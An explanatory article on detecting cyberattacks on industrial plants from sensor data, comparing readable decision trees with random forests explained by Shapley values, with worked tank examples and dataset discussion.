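# Explainable tree-based detection of attacks on industrial plants, and what tracing an alarm to a sensor can tell operators

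## How attacks on a plant are detected from its sensor data

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power distribution or chemical production. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, mostly valves and pumps, change it. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers turn the sensors' measurements into commands for the actuators. Many of these controllers are now connected to ordinary networks, some directly to the internet, and an outsider who reaches one can do physical harm. This risk has led to interest in attack detectors, programs that monitor a plant's data and raise an alarm when the data look like an attack. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) counted 130 new detection approaches for 2021.

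After an alarm, someone has to find the sensor or valve behind it. Fung, Zeng and Bauer observe in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that most machine-learning detectors only classify the whole plant as normal or anomalous. Explainable detection aims to show where the problem is as well. Much of it relies on decision trees and random forests. A decision tree classifies a record by a sequence of threshold tests ("is the level above 1.8 metres?") that ends in a leaf. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each grown on a different resampling of the data.

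### One tank and a false reading

Suppose a tank should hold between 0.5 and 2 metres of water. A sensor measures the level every second and sends it to a controller, which opens the inlet valve when the reading falls to 0.8 metres and closes it when the reading reaches 1.8. As customers draw water, the level falls until the valve opens, then rises until the valve closes. This is a control loop, and it produces two signals, or series of values over time, one for the water level and one for the valve position.

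An attacker who gets between the sensor and the controller while the tank is filling could send a constant reading of 1.2 metres in place of the true level. The reading never reaches 1.8 metres, so the controller, working as programmed, never closes the valve, and the tank overflows if more water comes in than customers draw. Fung and colleagues describe such attacks as substitutions, in which the system receives the attacker's series x′(t) during some time interval and the true series x(t) outside it. The same description covers a falsified command to a valve or pump.

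The recorded data show a water level of 1.2 metres and an open valve, which are both normal values, and they show no overflow. Only the combination is unusual, because the level stays constant while water should be flowing in. This can also happen without an attack, for example on a hot afternoon when customers draw water as fast as the valve lets it in.

Real attacks on water plants are usually cruder than this. In late August 2026, foreign hackers broke into two small Colorado water systems, disabled alarms and remote access, and altered pumping cycles. Vicens (2026), in *Foreign hackers targeted Colorado water systems in August, governor’s office says*, reported that each utility serves fewer than 200 people, that the utilities dealt with the intrusions themselves, and that service and water quality did not suffer. A wave of attacks some weeks earlier, which reached about 100 water entities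 in roughly a dozen states, had worse results. Victims reported flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's public warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

In a campaign related to that year's attacks, intruders changed the data on operators' screens and disabled the controllers' own shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing (FBI, CISA and partner agencies, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). This is a good reason to run a detector separately from the controllers. The July attackers mostly changed network addresses and passwords, which cut utilities off from their own equipment. A detector that gets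 its readings through the same controllers would have lost those readings too. It would have a much better chance of catching altered pumping cycles, as in Colorado.

Preventing attacks would be better than detecting them, but protections are hard to add to an old plant. Lamberts and colleagues note that industrial equipment stays in service for up to 30 years and often lacks the processing power for cryptography. Modbus, a common protocol for industrial messages, does not by default check who sent a command. A detector only reads data, so a utility can add one without replacing anything.

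### Process data and network traffic

A detector can monitor process data or network traffic. Process data are the sensor readings and actuator states. Network traffic consists of the messages that carry them, and a traffic detector uses properties of each message, such as its source, destination and length.

Network traffic and process data are suited to detecting different attacks. Traffic shows an unknown machine issuing commands, or an intruder relaying messages between two devices, possibly before the water is affected. Process data show the physical consequences of an attack, whatever route the attacker took. A malicious engineer who reprograms a controller from a legitimate workstation may send no suspicious messages, but the process data will still show the pumps running at the wrong times.

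Process data also make an alarm easier to trace, because each signal has a physical counterpart. If the signal behind an alarm is the tank level, an engineer can walk to the tank and compare the water with the reading. Fung and colleagues make this point when they distinguish process data from the inputs to ordinary intrusion detection, which are often statistics derived from network traffic. A person must interpret those statistics before deciding what to do. An unusual average message length, for example, may have many causes on different machines, and it does not correspond to anything an engineer can inspect in the plant. The distinction is not absolute, since messages also carry readings and setpoints, and some traffic detectors use those values too.

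### Attack classifiers and models of normal operation

Detectors also differ in what they learn from. An attack classifier trains on records that carry a label, normal or attack, and learns to tell them apart. A model of normal operation trains only on attack-free data and flags departures from it. (The literature also calls the former supervised or knowledge-based, and the latter one-class, behaviour-based or unsupervised.)

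The simplest model of normal operation is MinMax, the introductory example in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* by Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024). It takes the lowest and highest value of each signal in normal data, widens the range by a margin, and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside it. In the tank example, the frozen level of 1.2 metres lies well inside the range, so MinMax misses the attack. A more complex method searches normal data for rules that always hold. Lamberts and colleagues give the example that the level is below its maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. The false reading satisfies this rule too, even while the real tank overflows.

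A model that relates the signals over time can catch the attack. Several published detectors are neural networks that take a window of recent plant states and predict the next one. For the tank, such a network would predict a rising level when the valve is open, but the observed level would be flat. The difference between the predicted and observed values is the prediction error. The detector adds up the prediction errors of all signals and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so the alarm by itself does not point to a particular signal.

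An attack classifier could also catch the frozen level if its training data contained something similar labelled "attack". Such data is hard to get because the owner of a working plant would have to attack it to record any, and hardly any owner of a waterworks will do that. Models of normal operation don't need attack data, but someone must choose their margin or threshold, and there is little to guide the choice without attacks to test it on. If it is too tight, the hot afternoon sets off an alarm, and if it is too loose, the model misses attacks. A classifier learns its boundaries from examples of both normal operation and attacks. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier comparisons which found that detectors trained only on normal data generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than classifiers do. It is disputed how much of this advantage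 classifiers keep against unseen attacks, which are of types absent from their training data.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no attack is under way. The cause may be a faulty sensor, an unusual but normal state of the plant, or an error by the model. Because researchers are looking for attacks, an alarm about a broken level sensor counts as a mistake in nearly every published score, even though an operator would want to know about the fault.

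Precision and recall measure how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack records on which it raises an alarm. Suppose the tank produces 10,000 records, of which 100 fall within attacks, and a detector raises an alarm on 120 records, 80 of them during attacks. Its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. The other 40 alarms are false, and the detector misses 20 attack records. Many studies report only the F1 score, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall), which is 0.73 in this example.

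Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. The detector in the example raises a false alarm on 40 of 9,900 normal records, or 0.4 per cent. If 22 per cent of the records were attacks, as in one of the most popular datasets in the field, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.98. On a plant where 10 records in 10,000 are attacks, it would detect 8 of them and raise about 40 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

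### The recorded attacks

Most of the evidence comes from four sources of data, which Fung and colleagues and Wolsing and colleagues describe.

| Dataset | Plant | What the attacks changed | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment testbed, Singapore | Values of one or more sensors or actuators | 32 attacks, with 43 manipulations |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed, Singapore | Values of one or more sensors or actuators | 15 attacks, with 24 manipulations |
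| Gas pipeline | Miniature gas pipeline with Modbus traffic | Setpoints, reported sensor readings and more; some attacks only gather information | 35 types, with 60,048 attack records among 274,628 |
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulation of an anonymised chemical process | Sensor and actuator values | 286 synthetic anomalies in the version by Fung and colleagues |

The SWaT and WADI datasets each have two parts. The first records only normal operation. During the second, the people running the testbed carried out attacks one after another, holding some sensor or actuator at false values for a fixed time. They noted when each attack began and ended and which component they had manipulated, so researchers can check whether a method traces an alarm to the right component. This split suits models of normal operation, which can be trained on the first part and tested on the second. Training an attack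 classifier requires dividing the second part, because some of the 32 attacks in SWaT or 15 in WADI must be used for training, which leaves fewer for testing.

These datasets contain few separate attacks. A recording may hold thousands of attack records, but records from the same attack closely resemble each other, and a plant owner wants to know what share of separate attacks a detector would find. Detecting one more or one fewer attack in WADI changes that share by almost seven percentage points. The gas pipeline dataset seems far richer and is the usual choice for attack classifiers, but its records are Modbus messages, so the results partly reflect network traffic. The simulated chemical process can provide any number of manipulations, but it is not a real plant. Few studies use a second dataset to make up for the weaknesses of the first. The 609 publications that Lamberts and colleagues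 analysed used an average of 1.3 datasets each.

### What an attribution can be asked

An attribution scores each signal by how much it contributed to a detector's output on one record. For the tank, it might give 0.7 to the valve position and 0.1 to the level. Shapley values, one of the best-known ways to compute these scores, average a signal's effect on the output over all orders in which signals can be revealed. In a plant with many signals, an operator would check the highest-scoring signal first.

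That use of the ranking runs together three questions, which can have different answers.

An attribution can identify what moved the model's output. Suppose a random forest raises an alarm while the level reading is frozen, but does so because the valve has been open for a very long time, as it was in many attacks in the training data. An attribution that ranks the valve first is then correct as a description of the forest.

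Another question is which component the attacker manipulated. Here it was the level sensor, so attributing the alarm to the valve is wrong for this question. An engineer who follows that attribution will inspect a working valve, which is open because the controller opened it.

The last question is what caused the disturbance. It might be an intruder, a float jammed at 1.2 metres, or a change to the controller's program that falsifies no reading. On the hot afternoon, nobody has manipulated anything, and the cause is customer demand, which neither of the tank's two signals measures. The attribution still produces scores, because it can only divide the output among the signals the model has. When an alarm is false, there is no manipulation to identify, but the operator still needs to know the cause. The notes that come with SWaT and WADI name the manipulated components, which does not help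 to find it.

Researchers take three main approaches to tracing an alarm to its source. Some favor a single decision tree small enough for an engineer to read, so that the threshold tests leading to the alarm explain it. Others prefer a random forest, which is too large for anyone to read in full, and compute an attribution for each alarm. A third group distrusts any training on known attacks and models normal operation instead, then starts the search for the source with the signals that departed furthest from the model's predictions.

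## The case for decision trees that can be read directly

A decision tree that fits on one page is the most direct way to trace an alarm to a signal. The main dispute is whether a tree that small can detect attacks well enough.

### How training chooses the tests

In an invented example, the controller of a small water tank closes the inlet valve when the level reaches about 800 millimetres. A recording of the tank contains 1,000 records, 100 of them from attacks, and training has to find tests that separate the attacks from the rest. This requires a measure of how mixed a group of records is. The usual measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of records in the group that are attacks. It is 0 when the group contains only one kind of record, and its maximum is 0.5, when half are attacks. For the whole recording, p is 0.1, so the impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

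The algorithm tries every possible threshold on every signal. Each threshold splits the records into two groups, and the algorithm averages their impurities, weighted by group size. Suppose 800 records have a level of 800 millimetres or less and none of them is an attack, while 200 have a higher level and 100 of those are attacks. The impurities are 0 and 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If a threshold of 700 millimetres leaves 400 records above it, including the same 100 attacks, the impurities are 0 and 0.375, and the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. The 800-millimetre threshold lowers the impurity more, so it becomes the first test.

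The search then repeats inside each group. The low-level group is pure and needs no further test. Among the 200 high-level records, the inlet valve is open in 100, of which 90 are attacks, and closed in the other 100, of which 10 are attacks. Both groups have an impurity of 0.18, so testing the valve lowers the impurity within the high-level branch from 0.50 to 0.18. If training stops here, the tree has three leaves, and each leaf takes the majority label of its records. The tree raises an alarm only when the level is high and the valve is open. On the training data, it detects 90 of the 100 attack records and raises 10 false alarms, perhaps from moments when the valve had not finished closing.

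Statisticians call this procedure CART, for classification and regression trees. It dates from 1984. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Random Forests* that CART can favour variables with many possible split points, because these have more chances to produce a large drop in impurity. A level recorded to the millimetre has hundreds of possible thresholds, while an open-or-closed valve has one. When the two separate the attacks about equally well, the tree is more likely to test the level, and an engineer tracing the alarm may never learn about the valve. Conditional inference trees, a later variant, reduce this bias by choosing the signal with a statistical test before looking for a threshold.

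### Reading an alarm off the path

Suppose the tree raises an alarm on a record with a level of 830 mm and an open inlet valve. Following the record from the top of the tree to its leaf gives the explanation "level above 800 mm and inlet valve open". This fully explains the model's output, because no other signal in the record affected it and every record with these two properties will set off the same alarm. The alarm also makes physical sense, since a working controller would have closed the valve by then. The engineer still has to find out whether someone forced the valve, changed the controller's program or tampered with the level reading.

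The path also shows the smallest change that would have cancelled the alarm. Closing the valve would move the record to the neighbouring leaf, which is normal. Lowering the level by 30 millimetres would move it to the normal leaf on the other side of the first test. Researchers call a statement of such a change a counterfactual explanation. For a complicated model, a search for one may miss the best answer, but for a small tree a program can check every normal leaf and list what would have to change. Someone must still decide whether 30 millimetres of water is a smaller change than one valve movement. A change that cancels the alarm also may not solve the problem, because draining a little water would silence this detector while the valve stayed stuck open.

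### Rudin's argument against explaining afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objected to the common practice of training a black box, a model too complicated for anyone to follow, and then adding a second method to explain it. She wrote that readable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

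Rudin first argues that an added explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's output may use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. The same mistake is easy to make in a plant, where signals are physically linked. When a pump starts, flow and pressure rise, so an explanation could point to the pressure when the detector had used the pump signal.

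Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as plant data do. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. She suggests that simple models can do well because, if a dataset allows a large number of different models with nearly equal accuracy, known as a large Rashomon set, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory that may or may not hold, and a given plant's data may not have a large Rashomon set.

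Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A utility could apply this rule when buying a detector by first training a small decision tree, then asking the vendor how many more attacks its product detects than the tree does.

Rudin's cases come from courts, hospitals, lenders and grid maintenance, and few of them involve an opponent who wants to fool the model. She answers the worry that people will game a transparent model by saying that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed. That answer is weaker for attack detection. An intruder who steals the tank's tree learns to hold the level at 799 millimetres, and although a better tree would leave less room for this, any threshold leaves some readings that don't raise an alarm. The first step of her argument applies fully only to explanations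 that imitate a model with a second model, which Shapley values computed from a forest's own trees do not do.

### A comparison on network traffic

Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for attack detectors in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, and tested it on network traffic rather than process data. One dataset comes from a 5G testbed and has 1,215,890 traffic flows with 91 features each. Of these flows, 39 per cent are benign, and the rest are port scans and denial-of-service attacks, which mostly flood a target with messages. The other dataset, UDPLag, has 674,463 flows with 77 features each, but only 4,016 flows (0.6 per cent) are benign.

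With so few benign flows, a detector that labelled every flow an attack would be 99.4 per cent accurate on UDPLag. Subasi and colleagues therefore recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The MCC equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, TN is the number of normal records without an alarm, and FN is the number of missed attacks. The tank's tree has an accuracy of 0.98, but its MCC is (90 × 890 − 10 × 10) / √(100 × 100 × 900 × 900), or 0.89.

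The researchers compared a decision tree with a ridge classifier (a simple linear model) and a neural network with two hidden layers of ten nodes. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy, 5G | MCC, 5G | Accuracy, UDPLag | MCC, UDPLag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.9996 | 0.9991 | 0.99996 | 0.9966 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.9913 | 0.9817 | 0.9994 | 0.9440 |
| Neural network | 0.9996 | 0.9992 | 0.9998 | 0.9846 |

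The tree matched the network on one dataset and beat it on the other. Subasi and colleagues cite similar scores for trees on many other public traffic datasets, and conclude that developers should start with trees or groups of trees and avoid deep networks. The result partly reflects how easy the datasets are, since floods of messages are much easier to distinguish from ordinary traffic than a frozen tank level is from an ordinary one. The trees also had no depth limit, which is the default in scikit-learn, a popular software library, and the researchers drew only the top three levels. A tree small enough to read on one page might score lower.

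To explain each model, the researchers ranked its features by importance in several ways, including SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and permutation importance, the loss in performance after shuffling a feature's values. For trees they also used the total drop in impurity that each feature produces. On the 5G data, the trees had the same top two features under all three methods, whatever the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). On UDPLag, three methods and two seeds gave six rankings, each with a different top feature. Small changes in how they trained the neural network, such as a different batch size or optimiser, also changed its top features, although standard scores moved by no more than 0.1 per cent and the MCC by no more than 2 per cent.

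They also devised a check they call cross-explanation. They took the three most important features according to one model and method, trained a new tree on only those three, and counted the set as transferable if the tree reached an MCC of 0.95. One of five sets passed on the 5G data and four of eleven on UDPLag. The test is harsh because a tree may fail only for lack of a fourth feature.

Subasi and colleagues conclude that lists of important features have no practical value for security staff, even when the lists come from decision trees (DTs). Their trees changed with the random seed, and they write that these inconsistencies "nullify the value of DTs' intrinsic feedback". That goes further than their evidence. Trees trained with different seeds are different models, so their rankings can differ and each still be right about its own tree. A ranking for a whole model also gives little information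 about the path one record takes through an installed tree, which stays the same until someone retrains it. The results do show that it is a mistake to read a list of important features as a fact about the attack.

They advise researchers to use counterfactuals, or explanations that compare a record with typical examples. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) follows the first suggestion. It generates a benign counterpart for each attack record, then summarises the results with a simple decision tree trained to tell the two groups apart. The paths to leaves that are more than 90 per cent benign become general rules. Rudin is less hopeful about counterfactuals for black boxes, because the best one depends on how hard each change would be for the person who has to make it, and the model does not contain that information.

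### What a plant gains from readable thresholds

An engineer can compare a learned threshold with the plant's design. *PARs* (2023), which learns if-then rules rather than trees, includes a rule for the SWaT water treatment testbed that links a reading of 811 or more from the first tank's level sensor to a particular state of valve MV101. In one attack, the valve was not in that state, and it was the component with the abnormal value. Anyone who knows at what level the controller should move the valve can judge within a minute whether 811 is sensible.

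Thresholds can also reveal that a detector has learned something irrelevant. In *Learning to Explain Cyberattacks*, Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues extracted the most influential tests from a random forest that classified traffic from internet-connected devices. One was whether a group of packets contained fewer than two acknowledgements, which was true of 74 per cent of denial-of-service samples and only 1 or 2 per cent of benign ones. They suggest using such thresholds directly as alert conditions. But they warn that if the attack traffic were collected over longer time windows than the benign traffic, tests on packet counts might reflect only that difference. Similarly, a tree trained on plant data might learn a test on water temperature because all the attacks took place on one warm afternoon. An engineer reading the tree would see that test and question it.

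Trees also need little computing power, though this is a smaller advantage. In the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues, a single tree was among the fastest models to train, with a median of less than nine seconds in their simulations, so a utility can easily retrain it after replacing a pump. Running a tree takes even less time, since a tree with five levels contains at most 31 tests and each record passes through at most five of them. *SRLR* (2025) reports measurements for a comparable detector, whose learned rules are not trees. In a simulated control system, checking the rules added 1.91 milliseconds on average, and the stored data and logs took up 67.6 kilobytes over 20 minutes. Those rules ran in the supervisory software rather than on a controller, but the figures are low enough to suggest that small hardware could run them.

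### Trees too large to read

A tree with 20 levels can have about a million leaves, too many for anyone to read as a whole. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) treats trees as interpretable only when the designer limits both their size and the number of features they use. Rudin cites psychological research finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

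One reply is that an operator needs only the path behind the current alarm. Rudin points out that even when a model has hundreds of rules, the single rule that applied can justify a decision. Long paths can often be shortened, too. Tests for a level above 500, above 700 and above 800 millimetres amount to one test for a level above 800. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Networks using Machine Learning* (2019) describes how C4.5, another classic tree algorithm, turns every path into a rule, examines what happens when it drops each condition, and usually ends up with far fewer rules than the tree had leaves. This helps with individual alarms, but an engineer who wants to check the whole detector before installing it still has to read all the rules.

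The better reply is to look for a small tree from the start. CART is greedy: it picks the best test at each point without looking ahead. Rudin objects that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. She would rather minimise the share of misclassified records plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, the tank's tree scores 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05. A tree without any test calls everything normal and scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. A tree with only the level test does worse, at 0.10 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.12, because it adds a leaf without reducing errors. Half of the high-level records are attacks, so either label still gets 100 records wrong. An algorithm that added a test only if it immediately reduced errors would therefore stop before the first test and produce a detector that never raises an alarm.

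Gini impurity avoids the trap in this example, but not always. Suppose a valve and a pump should always be on or off together, each is on half the time, and an attack puts them in opposite states. Neither signal alone helps detect an attack, so testing either one doesn't lower the impurity, even though the two together identify every attack.

Finding the best small tree used to take too long for most purposes. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, observed that greedy choices harm a tree most near the top. Their algorithm tries all combinations of tests for the first few levels, assuming greedy choices below them, then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. In their experiments with trees of up to five levels, it was often more than 100 times faster than other methods, with almost no loss in tree quality. On a bicycle rental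 dataset it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an optimal method. They cite earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. The algorithm needs yes-or-no features, so someone must first convert sensor readings using candidate thresholds. None of the datasets in the main experiments came from an industrial plant.

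### A different tree from almost the same data

Suppose the tank also has a pressure sensor at the bottom. Pressure rises with the water level, so a test on pressure separates the attacks almost as well as a test on level. Removing a few records from the training data may put the pressure test first in the tree, which can change every test below it. The tree may be just as accurate, but an engineer tracing the same alarm would now check a different instrument. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, quote a warning from earlier work that "one should not interpret parts of a model which are not stable".

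Rudin considers the instability an advantage. If many trees are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. For one credit dataset, Babbar and colleagues found at least 528 trees whose scores, including the penalty for leaves, were within 0.01 of the best possible. A plant engineer could pick a tree that tests the level and the valve and reject one that tests water temperature. This is a good way to set up a detector, but the engineer has to choose again after each retraining, or the explanations will change without anyone deciding they should.

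Some methods reduce the instability. *COMNETS* (2025), a study of wireless networks, trained an optimised tree on 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the data and got the same structure each time. However, the tree's tests use weighted sums of several features, and an engineer cannot look up a design limit for a sum such as 0.4 times the level plus 0.2 times the pressure. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) built a single tree to represent a random forest. Over 100 repetitions, its predictions varied less than those of an ordinary decision tree with about the same number of leaves. That seems the more useful result for a plant, although the paths through the tree may still vary even when its predictions are stable.

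Another remedy for instability is to resample the data and average the results, as a random forest does. Edelhertz and colleagues confirmed, on records used to determine causes of death, that this can make unstable classifiers much more stable, though it can make stable ones slightly less so. Averaging over a set of near-optimal models helped only when the models' predictions differed enough. With either method, the operator loses the single readable path that made the tree attractive.

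### One tree against a forest

A single tree may also detect fewer attacks than a forest would. The traffic study by Subasi and colleagues does not settle this, because it compared trees with a linear model and a neural network. One possible compromise is to train a forest and then extract a small model from it. Extraction typically starts by treating every path in the forest as a rule. *SR4-Fit* (2026) represents each rule as a 1 when all its conditions hold and a 0 otherwise, and limits the number of rules. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), sets of 10 rules kept most of the original accuracy, with a median loss of about 10 per cent of R², the share of variation that a model explains. R² applies to predicting quantities, so this loss does not translate directly into missed attacks.

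Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods for turning a forest into a readable model, on 67 real datasets and 11 simulations, and found that none was best at everything. The inTrees method, which removes unnecessary conditions from the forest's paths and arranges the best rules in an ordered list, had the best average rank for classification. It agreed with the forest more closely than the other methods did and ranked above a tree trained directly on the data, so a readable detector may well gain from starting with a forest. But the comparison required most of the trees to have at least 10 per cent of the training records in each leaf. A plant where attacks make up one record in a thousand could not use that setting, because every leaf would consist almost entirely of normal records.

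They also found that a small model extracted from a forest can reproduce its outputs while relying on different variables. In one simulation, the method that best matched the forest's predictions used few of the same variables. If a utility installs the extracted rules as its detector, the rule that applies is the actual reason for the alarm. But if it keeps the forest running and shows operators the rules as an explanation, they may inspect a component that had little to do with the forest's output.

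## The case for random forests with an attribution for each alarm

A small model extracted from a forest may rely on different signals than the forest does. Supporters of random forests avoid this problem by explaining each alarm from the forest's own trees. An algorithm for tree models can calculate exactly how much each signal contributed to the alarm.

### How a forest is built

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001. The method grows many decision trees and adds randomness at two points, as *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) describes. First, each tree learns from its own random sample of the training records. If there are 1,000 records, the program draws 1,000 times and puts each record back before the next draw, so some records appear several times and about 37 per cent never appear. Second, at each test in a tree, the program considers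 only a random subset of the signals. A common size is the square root of the total, so in a plant with 49 signals the program picks the best threshold among 7.

For a new record, each tree outputs the share of attacks in the leaf that the record reaches, and the forest averages these shares. If three trees output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, their average is 0.7, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm.

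Averaging the trees' outputs reduces their variance, which here means how much the output for a given record changes when the model is trained on different recordings. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) derives that a forest's variance is roughly the variance of one of its trees times the correlation between trees. For example, if a single tree's output has a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, and the correlation between trees is 0.25, the forest's variance is about 0.01. Its standard deviation is then about 0.1, half the tree's.

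Trees grown on resampled records alone tend to be highly correlated. For example, if a tank has a level sensor and a pressure sensor at the bottom, the level may separate attacks from normal operation slightly better, and nearly every tree would then test it first. When each split can use only a random subset of the sensors, the level is sometimes unavailable and the tree uses the pressure instead. The trees then make different errors, and more of these cancel out.

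*Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) cites several recent results that challenge an influential textbook's claim that forests improve on single trees only by lowering variance. In simulations, *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) found that random subsets of signals can also reduce bias, the part of the error that averaging cannot remove, although this may depend on the data. The subsets also allow trees to test signals that look uninformative near the top. This could help with a valve and a pump that should always be on or off together, where neither signal is useful alone. If the random draw leaves out the more promising signals, a tree may test the valve, and a test of the pump below it then identifies every attack.

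Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, compared a single tree with a forest of 150 trees on network traffic from internet-connected devices, training both on the same 5 million flows. On 163,513 benign test flows, the tree raised about 1,590 false alarms and the forest about 370. The forest missed slightly more attacks, with a recall of 0.969 against the tree's 0.972. At these rates, a plant that records its state every second would have about 840 false alarms a day with the tree and 200 with the forest, though many would be consecutive seconds of one event. The single tree could grow 20 levels deep, so a tree small enough to fit on one page would probably have done worse.

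An overly simple model may also mislead the people who read it. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a medical outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model lost accuracy and began to give weight to irrelevant variables. This happened much less with boosted trees, which are grown one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A small decision tree copes with curves better than a linear model does. But if detecting attacks on a plant takes a tree with 40 leaves and the owner allows only 5, the tests in the smaller tree may also give a poor picture of which signals matter.

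But Tolay's forest follows 150 paths to produce an alarm, each with up to 20 tests. Lundberg and colleagues say that listing such paths is unhelpful for most models.

### Dividing an alarm among the signals

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. Each partner's share is the increase in proceeds when that partner joins, averaged over all the orders in which the partners could have joined one at a time. The same method can explain an alarm by treating the signals as the partners and the detector's output as the proceeds.

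This requires defining the output when only some signals have "joined". Let v(S) be the average output when the signals in the set S have their values from the alarm and all other signals take values from background data, a set of reference records. A forest's attributions are the averages of its trees' attributions, so the small tank tree from the earlier example can illustrate the calculation. It outputs 0 for a low level, 0.10 for a high level with a closed valve, and 0.90 for a high level with an open valve. In this example, the background data contain no attacks. The level is low with the valve open in 50 per cent of the records, low with the valve closed in 30 per cent, and high with the valve closed in 20 per cent.

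The alarm to explain has a high level and an open valve.

| Signals revealed | Calculation | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Level only | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valve only | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Both | output for the alarm itself | 0.90 |

If the level comes first, it raises the output from 0.02 to 0.50, an increase of 0.48. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.18 to 0.90, an increase of 0.72. The level's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.60. The valve adds 0.16 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its value is 0.28. The two values sum to 0.88, the difference between the alarm's output of 0.90 and the baseline of 0.02.

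For M signals, the Shapley value of signal i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of signals that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of signals in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the signals in S come before i. With two signals, both fractions are 1/2, as in the example.

Shapley values are the only attribution of this kind with all three of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. A signal that never changes the average output gets a score of zero. If the model is changed so that a signal adds at least as much to the output as before, regardless of which other signals are already known, the signal's score does not fall.

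A simpler method lacks the last property. It follows the record down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the signal just tested. Suppose a tree raises an alarm only when two valves are both open, and each is open half the time, independently of the other. The average output is 0.25 at the top of the tree, 0.5 after the first valve is found open and 1 after the second is too. The method credits the first valve with 0.25 and the second with 0.50, although their roles are identical and only the test order differs. Shapley values give each valve 0.375. Lundberg and colleagues also compared the methods with how people divided the credit in 12 simple scenarios, and Shapley values agreed with the people in all of them.

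A pair of scores still contains less information than the path "level above 800 millimetres and inlet valve open", because it gives no threshold and doesn't show that the two conditions matter together. Lundberg and colleagues partly solve the second problem by calculating how much of the output comes from each pair of signals in combination. For the tank, the combination accounts for 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.24, the level by itself for 0.48 and the valve by itself for 0.16. An engineer can look for the threshold by lowering the level in the record and running the detector again.

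### How TreeSHAP avoids the exponential sum

Computing the formula directly is impractical for a real plant, because 50 signals form about 10¹⁵ sets. General-purpose programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of the sets, which is slow and gives slightly different scores each time. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates for one of their medical datasets, with 333 variables, would have taken almost two days of processor time.

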